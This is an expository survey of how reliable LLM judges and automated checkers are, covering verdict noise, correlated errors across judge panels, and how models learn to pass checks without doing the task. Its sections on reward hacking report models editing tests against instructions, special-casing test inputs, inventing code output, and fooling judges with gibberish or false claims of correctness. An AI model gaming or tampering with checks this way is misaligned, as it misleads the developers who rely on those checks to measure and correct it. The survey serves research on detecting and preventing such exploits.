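Computers round numbers, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. With three significant digits, for example, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. But if the computer adds 4 + 4 first, it then adds 8 to 1,000 and rounds the result to 1,010. A language model performs a huge number of such additions for every token. Cloud providers process requests from many users in batches, and the size of a batch can change the order of the additions.

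The resulting differences are tiny, but they can change which token the judge picks when two tokens have almost the same probability. Everything the judge writes afterwards can then differ, including the verdict. This would also explain why flips are concentrated in certain comparisons.

There are two other likely causes. Many large models send each token through only some of their parts, called experts, and in some systems the choice of experts can depend on which other requests are in the batch. Providers also spread requests across different hardware. Ayyagari took all three explanations from earlier work and did not test them, since outside users of a cloud service cannot see how it handles their requests.

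### Averages and single decisions

Random flips matter less for a benchmark score than their frequency suggests, because they mostly cancel out. If a judge passes a response with probability *q*, two runs disagree with probability 2*q*(1 − *q*), which is twice the variance of a single verdict. For a benchmark with *N* questions and an average flip rate *f*, the standard deviation that independent flips add to the score is therefore:

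√(f / 2N)

With a flip rate of 5% and 500 questions, this is 0.7 percentage points. The choice of questions matters more. For a model that passes half of them, the score would vary across different sets of 500 similar questions with a standard deviation of about 2.2 points.

Ayyagari's results fit this estimate. Across ten runs with Gemini as the judge, no model switched between beating and losing to the baseline, and the top five always contained the same models. Six of the nine adjacent pairs in the Arena-Hard ranking were too close to separate statistically, but a perfectly stable judge would have left the same number unresolved, because 500 prompts are too few to separate them. Noise had more effect with other judges. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the set of top three models differed in more than half of all pairs of runs.

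Changing the judge had a larger effect than rerunning it. Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 disagreed on which model ranked higher in about 8 of the 45 pairs on Arena-Hard. Ayyagari also listed 15 expected rankings, for example because a company sells one model as better than another. Gemini reproduced 12 of them in all ten runs, but only 8 held in every run with every judge. Only Gemini ranked Gemini 2.5 Pro above Qwen3 235B, so it may have favoured its own responses. But the length limit had cut off some answers, and the judges may have treated these differently.

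Averaging over repeated benchmark runs does not remove a judge's systematic errors. It also does not help when a single verdict decides whether an agent may submit a piece of work, because one flipped verdict changes the outcome. In that case, the developer can run the judge several times and take a majority vote. In the example where a wrong answer has a 5% chance of passing, a majority of five independent votes reduces that chance to 0.1%. The chance that at least one of 20 wrong attempts passes then falls from 64% to 2.3%.

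In Yagubyan's data, matching the majority of all 50 runs with 95% probability took 11 votes on average, and 15 on the least stable questions. But the majority of 50 runs is only the judge's most frequent verdict, which may be wrong. Voting makes the judge's verdicts more consistent, including the wrong ones. If a judge passes a particular wrong answer 60% of the time, a majority of five votes passes it 68% of the time.

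Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) show in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* that repeated votes from the same judge can add little accuracy. They tested judges on LLMBar, which contains deliberately misleading pairs of responses. Qwen3 1.7B was right 46.3% of the time with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. Repeated votes from the Qwen3 judges had error correlations of at least 0.94, where 1 means that they always fail on the same pairs. Votes from the MiniMax judges varied more, but their error correlations were still between 0.66 and 0.71.

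### Stable judges can be wrong

A judge that always returned "correct" would be perfectly stable but useless. Norman and colleagues found a milder version of this problem in real judges. They reran judges at temperature zero and showed them each pair of responses in both orders. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash both scored above 0.95 for stability, on a scale where 1 means the verdicts never change. Because every pair appeared in both orders, a judge without position bias would choose each position equally often, but Qwen chose the response in one position about 69% of the time, and Gemini Flash about 63%.

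Stronger judges tend to have less position bias. In Yang and colleagues' tests, reversing the order of the responses changed 32.0% of Qwen3 1.7B's verdicts and 14.7% of MiniMax-M2.7's. A judge that reads one response at a time avoids this bias, but it can still consistently accept a particular kind of wrong answer. Comparing its verdicts with human labels could reveal this problem, but rerunning it would not. In training, a model can also learn to exploit consistent errors, which is mostly not true of random ones.

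Agreement between different judges can be misleading too. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026) compared the grades that three qualified examiners and 26 language models gave the same 15 essay answers from a mock Thai bar exam. Three leading models agreed with each other more than the examiners did (0.77 against 0.36 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement).

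Almost all of this difference came from one question. The grading rules did not specify how to treat an answer that reached the right conclusion without citing the decisive section of the law. Two examiners gave such answers 6 to 8 points out of 10, and the third gave 1 or 2. Of the 26 models, 22 gave scores in or near the two lenient examiners' range, and none consistently matched the strict examiner. The majority may well be right, and the sample is tiny. But a developer who saw only the models' scores would not have learned that the question could be graded in two ways.

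### Panels that share errors

A panel of different judges might correct the mistakes that a single judge repeats. In theory, a majority vote becomes more accurate with every additional judge, as long as each is right more often than not and their errors are independent. Kohli (2026) tested this in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* with nine judges from seven model families. The judges answered 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli took the majority answer of 100 people as correct.

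The number of independent votes to which a panel of *k* judges is equivalent depends on φ, the average correlation between the errors of two judges:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

If the judges' errors are independent, φ is 0 and nine judges count as nine votes. If all judges make exactly the same errors, φ is 1 and they count as one vote. Kohli measured a φ of 0.391, so the panel was worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.18 votes. Adding more judges of the same kind would not help much, because the panel's worth can never exceed 1/φ, or about 2.6 votes.

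The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best judge alone was right 71.8%. On two similar datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Developers cannot always use the best judge alone, because finding it requires labelled examples. But even with the correct labels, methods that weight the judges' votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy that the panel lost to shared errors.

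All nine judges agreed on 319 questions and were right on 90.9% of them, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have been right almost every time. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions, although Kohli's model of independent errors predicted less than one such case. Some of these may be disagreements about language more than mistakes, because Kohli deliberately included many questions that divided people. However, the effective number of votes was also about two on RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two responses and the panel was right about 93% of the time.

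Adding a different kind of checker may therefore help more than adding a tenth language model as a judge. Algebra software and program tests also make mistakes, but there is little reason to expect them to fail on the same responses as a language model.

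## How models learn to pass a check without doing the task

When a checker's verdict serves as the reward in training, an error in the verdict changes how the model responds in future. Some errors only slow training, but others teach the model to pass the check without doing the task.

### Random errors

For random errors, *J* (one minus the two error rates) predicts the direction of training. Rad and colleagues derive this from a simplified version of GRPO in which each response to a question is either right or wrong. If the model is right with probability *p*, training changes *p* at a rate of:

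η × (J / σ) × p²(1 − p)²

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Only *J* can be negative, so its sign determines whether accuracy rises or falls. With a *J* of 0.5, training needs roughly twice as many steps as with a perfect checker. The rate of change is also zero when *p* is zero, so a model cannot learn from a question it never answers correctly.

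In the Python experiment, the model's accuracy started at 12.8%. After 1,410 steps, it was 20.8% with correct verdicts, 18.6% with a *J* of 0.7, and 13.4% with a *J* of zero. With a *J* of −0.1, accuracy fell to 0.16%.

The theory also predicts that every run with a positive *J* will eventually reach the same accuracy, but these runs were too short to show it. The prediction doesn't hold if training includes a KL penalty, a common addition that keeps the model close to its starting point, because the final accuracy then also depends on *J*.

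Real models do not always learn as the theory predicts. In an experiment described by Gupta and Joshi, Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on a random share of questions (*The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper than the Summit*, 2025). With 40% reversed, Qwen2.5 7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. Llama 3.1 8B collapsed with 30% reversed, although *J* was 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning.

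Some models improve even when *J* is zero. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li et al., 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards. According to Gupta and Joshi, its MATH-500 score rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 with correct rewards. Most of the gain disappeared on the newer AIME 2025 problems, and models from other families gained little or got worse. One explanation is that Qwen had already seen MATH-500. Given 60% of each problem's text, it could reconstruct the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. Researchers still disagree about the cause, but a rising score on an old benchmark is weak evidence that a checker works.

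### Errors that follow a pattern

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) took a correct checker and added one known error at a time. The models had to calculate sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can calculate these exactly, so the researchers always knew which of the checker's verdicts were wrong. Before training, Qwen3 1.7B was right 20.6% of the time and OLMo3 7B was right 16.2% of the time. The table shows their accuracy after training.

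| Error added to the checker | Qwen3 1.7B | OLMo3 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Passes a random half of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Fails a random half of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Fails correct answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Passes answers within 10% of the correct one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Passes any response with a certain polite word | 64.3% | 54.3% |
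| Passes any response with a certain word from programming | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Consistently rejecting correct answers in one format did almost no damage, because the models stopped using that format. In a more extreme test, the checker rejected every response in English. Qwen soon learned to answer in Chinese, and its accuracy then rose much as usual. Models can adapt like this only if they can avoid the error. If a checker rejects every answer in some subject, the model gets no useful signal and cannot improve in that subject.

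The fixed false acceptances did much more harm. When the checker accepted answers close to the correct one, the models learned to give them, and after about 50 steps nearly every wrong answer passed. Almost all responses then earned the same reward, so training stalled. The polite word had a similar effect. The models put it at the start of mostly correct working and earned the reward whether or not they made a mistake later.

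The programming word led to a collapse because the models began to write computer code instead of adding the word to an ordinary solution. They could not run the code and made up its output. One such response gave about −33.05 for the sum above, which comes to 79.637.

To predict which triggers lead to a collapse, Egashira and colleagues define a trigger's conditional advantage. They calculate each response's advantage with the correct checker, then take the average over the responses that contain the trigger:

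C(t) = average true advantage of the responses that contain trigger t

If *C* is positive, responses with the trigger tend to be better than the others. The researchers tried 51 three-word phrases as triggers, with a separate training run for each. Among the more common phrases, those with a negative *C* led to a collapse, while those with a positive *C* only held the model back. One phrase with a *C* of −0.13 appeared in 12.8% of responses at the start, and the model ended at 2%. Another with a *C* of 0.27 appeared in 12.1%, and the model ended at 68%. Rarer phrases with a negative *C* usually did little harm, because the model used them less as it learned to do the sums.

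The error also has to be reliable for models to learn to exploit it. When the programming word made the checker accept a wrong answer only half the time, the models did not exploit it, and training went almost as well as with a correct checker. This is probably because correct answers always earned the reward, so the word no longer helped once the model could solve most of the sums. When the word worked 80% of the time, the error delayed training substantially, and Qwen's accuracy fell before beginning to recover after about 100 steps.

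False acceptances that follow a fixed rule are therefore more dangerous than equally frequent random ones if the model can learn to trigger them. Passing a random half of all wrong answers lowered Qwen's score by 3.4 points. Passing wrong answers that contained the programming word lowered it by 85, although few responses contained the word at first. Measuring *J* before training would not have revealed the danger. In another test, the checker accepted close answers on only one side of the correct value, either too high or too low. This halved the range of wrong answers that passed, so the initial error rate fell and *J* rose, but the models ended up worse than when the checker accepted errors in both directions.

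Which errors matter also depends on the model. Qwen2.5 1.5B Instruct never wrote the programming word during training, so that error had no effect on it. But it collapsed under most tolerances for close answers, probably because it could already produce such answers. Its accuracy leveled off instead only with a relative tolerance of 0.0001, the value used in the cascade that Xin audited. These results come from one artificial arithmetic task, though the main ones held across three repeated runs and for a 32B version of OLMo3.

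### Why two studies of noisy rewards disagree

Two papers from spring 2026 seem to contradict each other. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) found that training could tolerate many wrong verdicts. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) found that wrong reference answers seriously harmed training.

Plesner and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B on short Python problems with three tests each. In their main experiment, they randomly reversed the test results for whole groups of responses to the same problem, drawing again each time the problem came up. With up to 20% of groups reversed, the final score was within 1 point of the score with correct test results, and with 30% it was about 2 points lower. The validation set had only 90 problems, so the true losses could be larger. At 20%, the confidence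 interval ran from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

Reversing a whole group does relatively little harm because it changes the sign of every advantage *A* without altering its size. If this happens with probability *q*, the average advantage is:

(1 − q)A + q(−A) = (1 − 2q)A

When the verdicts are reversed for 20% of groups, the model still gets 60% of the usual training signal toward correct answers. Reversing the verdict on a single wrong answer gives it the same reward as the correct ones in its group. When Plesner and colleagues reversed the verdicts on 10% of individual responses, the best score fell from 90.0% to 86.4%, compared with 89.1% when they reversed 10% of groups. *J* is 0.8 in both cases, so it does not fully determine the outcome even when errors are random.

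Zhu and Kang trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with wrong reference answers taken from the model's own mistakes. An earlier study had used the same data and found only a small drop in performance, but at least 16% of its supposedly wrong answers were correct. After Zhu and Kang removed these, the model scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 and 10.0 points lower on AIME problems than when it was trained with correct reference answers. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting an answer in a box.

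The main difference is that the errors Plesner and colleagues studied change from one encounter to the next, while a wrong reference answer stays the same. If errors are random, a model that revisits a problem will usually get a correct verdict the next time. With a wrong reference answer, every correct response fails, so *r* is 1 and *J* is 1 − *a* − 1 = −*a*. *J* therefore cannot be positive for that question, even if the average over all questions is high. The model also already tended to give these wrong answers, so it easily earned rewards for them. Its average reward was 149% higher than in training with correct references. Gupta and Joshi reconcile the two papers in the same way.

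The results are also closer than the titles suggest. With 10% wrong reference answers, Zhu and Kang measured a loss of 1.5 points. Plesner and colleagues measured a loss of 0.6 points with 10% of groups reversed, and a larger loss with single responses reversed. An imperfect checker was good enough in some of their experiments, but not when they replaced the tests with a 4B language model as judge. The model's true score peaked at 70.4%, compared with 87.1% under a 30B judge, and then fell while the 4B judge's rewards kept rising.

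Real reference answers can contain enough errors to affect training. Zhu and Kang reviewed 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for turning questions into database queries, and had to correct 62% of them. Five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters scored 5.7 to 12.1 points higher after training on the corrected examples than after training on the originals.

### Judges that respond to surface features

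TinyV reduces false rejections by rechecking the answers that a rule-based checker rejects. *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), another version of *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tests the same arrangement in training with other judges. With a rule-based checker alone, Qwen2.5 7B averaged 55.1% on six maths benchmarks. Adding an ordinary 1.5B DeepSeek model as a judge raised this to 58.3%. The gain was 3.2 points when a rule-based program marked the benchmarks, but 2.0 points when GPT-4o marked them.

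Huang and colleagues then fine-tuned the judge to make it more accurate. Among answers the rules had rejected, it recognised 62% of the correct ones, up from 49%, and its precision rose from 68% to 73%. But after about 450 training steps with this judge, the model's reward rose sharply without a similar rise in its true accuracy, which later collapsed. The model had learned to submit a single symbol or a long stretch of gibberish, which the judge often passed.

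To find out how common this weakness is, the researchers gave ten judges 13 kinds of deceptive answer to 471 problems. One small maths model passed 77.9% of the answers that came with a false assurance of correctness. Fine-tuning also made the DeepSeek judge easier to fool in some ways, raising its false acceptance rate for one kind of deceptive answer from 21.7% to 35.0%. Fine-tuning can therefore improve a judge's accuracy on ordinary responses while making it worse at handling the responses that training will eventually produce.

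Judges that wrote out their reasoning were generally easier to fool. Two versions of xVerify, a model that gives its verdict without reasoning first, passed at most 1.1% of the deceptive answers in the six categories that Huang and colleagues highlight. But a checker that is harder to fool is not necessarily much more useful in training. Gupta and Joshi report that replacing Math-Verify with xVerify improved the trained model by only 0.8 points.

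Another remedy is to train the judge on the exploits that have already worked. Gupta and Joshi describe a test of this from *AdvJudge-Zero*, by Li, Wu and Liu (2026). Without the extra training, 5 of 10 runs on MATH collapsed, mostly because the model learned to submit empty responses. Further training of the judge cut the average number of false acceptances per run from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses across two datasets. However, a new search still found inputs that the improved judges wrongly accepted 9% to 31% of the time. (Models can also exploit judges that score responses against a rubric.)

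### Checks that cover only part of the task

A checker can test an answer accurately and still accept one that doesn't do the intended task. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, gave models logic puzzles about trains. Each puzzle describes several trains and their cars, and labels each train as eastbound or westbound. The model has to find a rule that explains the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it has a red car". The checker applies the rule to the trains and accepts it if it labels every train correctly.

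Some models listed the eastbound trains by name instead of giving a rule for identifying them. Such a list produces the right labels but would be useless for a new train. Other responses looked like rules but only listed particular cars, so they are harder for a person to spot.

Helff and colleagues detect these shortcuts by renaming the trains and cars and running the check again on the same response. A rule about red cars still works after the change, but a list of the old names does not. A response that passes the first check but fails the second uses a shortcut. The method doesn't require access to the model's reasoning or internal workings.

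The GPT-5 and Olmo 3 models, which were trained with verifiable rewards, took such shortcuts, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Ministral, which were not, took none. Shortcuts were much more common on hard puzzles, with 458 in the harder ten levels and 40 in the easier ten. They also increased with more reasoning. GPT-5-mini took none at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high.

These model families differ in many ways besides their training, so comparing them cannot by itself show what caused the shortcuts. Helff and colleagues therefore trained two copies of the same model and varied only the checker. With the original checker, a gap opened between the reward and the share of responses that also passed after renaming. Gupta and Joshi report that the gap appeared after about 250 steps and reached 3.5 points out of 10 by step 500. When the reward depended on the check with new names, the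 gap stayed near zero.

This remedy removed the shortcut completely, but it was designed for one kind of puzzle. To apply the idea elsewhere, a developer has to know which changes to a problem should leave a correct response valid. Renaming would also not catch a rule that mentions no names but fits the given trains by coincidence. (In maths, a similar problem arises when a written solution reaches the right answer by faulty reasoning.)

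### Tests that wrong code can pass

Checkers for code usually run a set of tests, and an incorrect program can pass them. SWE-bench Verified is a widely used benchmark in which models fix real bugs in open-source software. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026), Rajan examined how easily wrong fixes could pass its tests. According to Gupta and Joshi, an automated attacker with several attempts per task found a passing fix that was known to be wrong for 28.5% of the sampled tasks, and for 18.4% with one attempt. For R2E-Gym, a collection of coding tasks for training, the figure was at least 25.0%.

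These figures are the shares of tasks with a weakness that someone can find. They are not false acceptance rates, because most wrong fixes to those tasks might still fail. The figures matter more for training, where a model makes many attempts and becomes more likely to repeat the ones that pass.

Tests written by a language model can help catch wrong solutions, but they can also reject correct ones. In Rajan's audit, a language model wrote new tests, and 61.9% of them rejected the correct fix. A procedure that ran each repair in an isolated environment before accepting it did better, fixing 9 of 11 exploitable tasks for a total of $3.60.

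Weak tests do not always lead to exploitation. Gupta and Joshi describe a training experiment by Zhang, *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), which used the same short Python problems as Plesner and colleagues. The original tests inflated the reward by 8.4 points but changed accuracy on other problems by only 0.2, and the share of false acceptances did not grow over 800 steps. Perhaps the gaps in the tests varied too much between problems for the model to learn a general trick. Zhang could also predict where wrong programs would pass by marking 16 responses per problem in advance. Repairing the 18 weakest sets of tests removed about half of these false acceptances.

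### Models that can alter the checker

A coding model often works in the same environment as its tests. If it has permission to change the test program, it can make any response pass, however thorough the tests are. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues built *Countdown-Code* (2026) to study how models learn to do this. The test program determines the reward, and a separate check shows whether the model has solved the problem.

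Gupta and Joshi report that only two of eight models learned to tamper with the tests from reinforcement learning alone, and their true performance levelled off. The researchers then trained six models on example solutions, 1.2% of which involved tampering, before reinforcement learning. Two of the six, both Qwen models, began to tamper within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true performance collapsed. At its peak, tampering appeared in 80% to 90% of responses. The other four models, including Llama 3.1 8B, tampered little or not at all.

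A few bad examples can teach some models to tamper, even before reinforcement learning starts. Selecting the examples with a separate check instead of the test program removed the tampering that models had learned from them. This doesn't help with models that discover tampering on their own.

For that case, Wu and Tang tried a different approach in *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026). They found a pattern in the model's internal activity that accompanied shortcuts, and reduced the advantage of responses that showed it strongly. This cut Phi-4-mini's tampering from 99.9% of responses to 24.9% and raised the share of coding problems it solved from 1.2% to 12.0%, according to Gupta and Joshi. The method requires access to the model's internals, and the researchers tested it on only one kind of exploit.

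The simplest protection is to prevent the model from accessing the checker. Gupta and Joshi cite Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), which tested 13 leading models on tasks with tools and found exploits in 0% to 22.3% of attempts, depending on the model. Securing the checkers cut the exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8% without lowering the models' success on the tasks. The benchmark tested finished models, so it does not show whether a model in training would eventually find another exploit.

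### Measuring the tendency to exploit tests

On an ordinary coding benchmark, it is often hard to tell whether a model has solved a task or exploited the tests. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this problem by making the tests contradict the task. For example, the instructions might ask for a function that identifies prime numbers, while a test passes only if the function reports that 7 is not prime. The instructions have priority, so an honest model should fail the tests, and every pass counts as cheating.

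The researchers altered tasks from SWE-bench and from LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. In one version they changed the expected result of one test, and in another they added a test that contradicted an existing one. For SWE-bench, they removed any altered task whose tests still passed with the original fix or with no fix at all. Models could read and edit the tests, and had up to ten attempts with feedback.

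GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one changed result, but on only 2.9% of the corresponding LiveCodeBench tasks. On the SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests, Claude models mostly cheated by editing the tests, despite instructions not to. OpenAI's models more often left the tests alone and used methods such as writing code that treated the test cases differently from other inputs.

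These rates depend heavily on the instructions. On LiveCodeBench tasks with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time with a loosely worded prompt, but only 1% of the time with instructions to stop and report any faulty test. The same change reduced o3's rate less, from over 85% to 33%. On the longer SWE-bench tasks, a strict prompt reduced GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%.

Hiding the tests nearly eliminated cheating but also made models worse at the original, solvable tasks. Letting models read the tests but not edit them restored their performance. Read-only access worked best for Claude Opus 4.1, which had mainly cheated by editing the tests. It could not stop models from writing code to fit the tests.

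*ImpossibleBench* is useful for comparing models or prompts under the same conditions. Its rates don't measure the share of ordinary tasks on which a model cheats, because a model that can solve a task honestly has less need for another way to pass. The rates also vary by model, and the study covers only models from 2025 or earlier, so its figures are weak evidence about current ones.

### Remedies that do not target one exploit

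If a developer knows a checker's error rates, the training program can adjust the rewards to compensate. Cai and colleagues use a correction that needs only the false rejection rate, which they estimate by sending about 10% of rejected responses to a small judge model. Gupta and Joshi report that the correction raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2 when a checker rejected correct answers in certain formats. With real checkers, the gain was 1.2 to 2.8 points. Zhu and Kang tried the same correction when the reference answers were wrong and found no consistent benefit, even when they supplied the true error rates. The method assumes that errors are equally likely for all correct answers, and nobody has tested it on an error that a model can learn to trigger.

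Few remedies for exploitable errors have been tested realistically. Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that tried one during reinforcement learning, each on a single task or a few models. No remedy they reviewed has worked against random, fixed and exploitable errors alike.

A more general option is to watch for a gap between the reward and the model's true performance. At each saved checkpoint, Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o mark responses to 1,000 training questions, which is how they noticed the exploit at step 450. This costs much less than using the better checker throughout training. But it only shows that something has gone wrong, and it doesn't work if the same exploit fools the better checker too.

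The better checker can also supply some of the rewards. Egashira and colleagues alternated between their faulty checker and a correct one. Using the correct one at every tenth step prevented most of the loss from errors that would otherwise have held the models back. For the programming word, this only slowed the collapse, and preventing the collapse required the correct checker at every second step. Even then, the models usually kept using the trigger and learned to combine it with correct answers. By then the faulty checker passed everything, so the models were learning almost entirely from the correct one.

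## Correct answers reached by wrong reasoning

An unsupported correct answer is a correct final answer that the response's reasoning does not establish. Better methods of extracting or comparing answers would not catch it, because the answer is right. These cases matter because people often read benchmark scores as evidence that a model can reason, and because training rewards everything in a passing response, including the faulty reasoning.

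### Four kinds of unsupported answer

A response can reach the correct answer because two errors cancel. One AIME problem concerns rhombuses whose corners lie on a certain hyperbola and whose diagonals cross at the origin. The task is to find the largest number that is less than BD², the square of one diagonal, for every such rhombus. The answer is 480. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows a response that wrongly assumed the rhombus was a square, for which BD² would be 960. The response also put the crossing point of the diagonals in the wrong place and treated it as a point on the hyperbola, which halved the result to 480.

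A model can also guess the answer or recall it from memory. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a response to another AIME problem that listed seven steps, carried out none of the calculations, and then stated the correct answer, 245. Some papers call a jump like this a "miracle step". In *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026), a model had to derive the shape of a hanging elastic rope. It got stuck, wrote that it remembered the shape as a parabola, and added a two-line justification.

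In other cases, a model finds the answer by searching instead of by the derivation that the problem's author wanted to test. Ren and colleagues describe a problem that gives the product of six consecutive primes, a 32-digit number, and asks for the primes. The model took the sixth root (about 200,162), tested nearby odd numbers for primality, and multiplied groups of primes until one product matched.

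Finally, the reasoning may contain an error that does not affect the conclusion. One problem from Wang and colleagues reduces to finding the whole-number part of ∛4 + ∛2 + 1. The model calculated this sum as about 3.318 instead of about 3.847, but the whole-number part is 3 either way. Wang and colleagues use this response to illustrate a calculation error, although their guidelines let annotators disregard minor errors that do not change the answer. This is the mildest of the four cases because correcting one number repairs the whole argument. Many of the errors that checkers find in reasoning are similarly harmless.

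A written proof can support an answer even if the model found that answer in some other way. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) studies whether written reasoning shows how a model reached its answer. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-4o wrote the equation y = 2 × y for a number of bananas, then used the correct 2 × 70 without mentioning the mistake. Conversely, among 69 correct answers from a reasoning model, Wang and colleagues found two in which the final explanation contained an error but the longer working before it did not.

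### How often this happens in maths

Wang and colleagues had people check every step of models' responses to problems from MATH, AIME and the olympiad problem set Omni-MATH. The share of responses with a correct answer but flawed reasoning rose with the difficulty of the problems. Logical errors, such as unjustified assumptions and misapplied theorems, were the most common fault. On AIME, Llama 3.1 70B had a higher share of such responses than Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B, a far smaller model trained specifically for maths.

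The problem also affects estimates of how much a model gains from many attempts. The measure pass@*N* counts a problem as solved if at least one of *N* responses has the right answer, so more attempts give a model more chances to guess correctly. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a random guess has a 0.1% chance of being right. The chance that at least one guess is right rises to 23% with 256 guesses and 64% with 1,024.

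In practice, a user wants one answer, so another model often picks the most promising response, a method called best-of-N. When Wang and colleagues counted only final answers, Qwen2.5-Math 72B had a much higher pass@N than best-of-N score on AIME, which suggested that better selection could greatly improve the results. The gap was considerably smaller when they counted only responses with sound reasoning, so many of the extra solutions were not worth picking, at least for someone who wanted a valid argument. Scores based on answers alone also stayed above those based on answers and reasoning at every *N* they tried, so generating more responses did not solve the problem.

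### Shortcuts on hard science problems

Ren and colleagues study guesses, recalled answers and searches, which they call solution hacking. A correct answer counts as hacked if, at an essential step, the model uses a shortcut in place of the ability that the problem tests. They decide this with three questions:

1. Does the shortcut replace a step that the problem is designed to test?
2. Does it bypass the intended ability, or is it another legitimate way to use it?
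3. Does the reasoning establish the answer, or only show that a candidate fits some of the conditions?

In one study, 21 specialists with PhDs in maths, physics or chemistry examined 300 solutions written by GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The problems came from olympiads and other hard sources, including Humanity's Last Exam. The specialists found shortcuts in 35.2% of the solutions. The researchers had deliberately included many solutions that an earlier detector had flagged, so this rate is not typical. Only one specialist labelled each solution, so the study does not show how often specialists would disagree.

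The researchers then built an automatic detector from the same three models. It flags shortcuts by majority vote, and no model votes on its own solutions. The detector found 61% of the shortcuts that the specialists had confirmed and wrongly flagged 17% of the clean solutions. It did worst in chemistry, where it found 44% of the shortcuts, probably because a judge often has to redo the chemistry to notice that a step is missing.

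This detector found shortcuts in 2.2% of solutions to easy textbook problems, 28.3% of those to competition problems and 37.4% of those to Humanity's Last Exam. These figures include solutions with wrong answers. Among correct answers on the two harder sets, the share with shortcuts ranged from 8.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 44.1% for GPT-4.1, a much weaker model. Difficulty was not the only factor. PHYBench is very hard, but its shortcut rate was only 16%, compared with 42% for the maths questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Its answers are formulas, which are harder to guess than whole numbers.

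Ren and colleagues regard their rates as lower bounds, because the detector missed 40 shortcuts and raised only 32 false alarms on the labelled solutions. But at these error rates, the detector would overcount shortcuts if fewer than 30% of solutions contained them. False alarms are probably rarer on ordinary solutions, though, since the detector flagged almost nothing on the easy problems. Correcting the results of the researchers' earlier detector for its errors also raised the estimates, for example from 31% to about 37% in maths. The true rates may well be higher than reported, but this is not certain for every model.

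### How shortcuts can change a ranking

To calculate a score without shortcuts, Ren and colleagues count only answers that are correct and that the detector did not flag:

score without shortcuts = accuracy × (1 − share of correct answers with shortcuts)

| Model | Correct answers | Share of these with shortcuts | Score without shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1% | 21.0% | 38.0% |
| Kimi-K3 | 46.9% | 11.0% | 41.7% |
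| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.0% | 8.2% | 40.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.0% | 21.2% | 33.1% |

GPT-5.5 leads Kimi-K3 by 1.2 points, 48.1% to 46.9%, when only final answers are checked. Excluding answers reached by shortcuts lowers GPT-5.5's score to 38.0% (48.1 × 0.79) and Kimi-K3's to 41.7% (46.9 × 0.89). GPT-5.5 then trails Kimi-K3 by 3.7 points and also falls behind Gemini.

Each model attempted about 320 problems, so GPT-5.5's original lead was about four problems and its later deficit about twelve. Neither gap is large. If the detector missed 39% of each model's shortcuts and raised no false alarms, the true scores would be about 32% for GPT-5.5 and 38% for Kimi-K3, and Kimi-K3's lead would grow. GPT-5.5 would regain the lead only if the detector missed a much larger share of Kimi-K3's shortcuts than of GPT-5.5's.

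Ren and colleagues also tested whether the three models from the labelled set could have solved the same problems without shortcuts. They told the models not to use shortcuts and let them decline to answer. Under the strictest instruction, accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, and the models declined 22.5% of the time. The score excluding answers reached by shortcuts fell less, from 34.7% to 31.3%. About five of the eight lost points had therefore come from shortcuts, but the models also lost some answers that the detector had accepted. A milder instruction, which allowed complete searches where no analytic method existed, lowered accuracy to 39.8% and left the score excluding shortcuts almost unchanged at 35.1%.

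### When a search is a legitimate method

One objection is that an efficient search can be a good way to solve a problem. Mathematicians test cases and chemists try candidate compounds, and both methods are usually allowed on benchmark questions.

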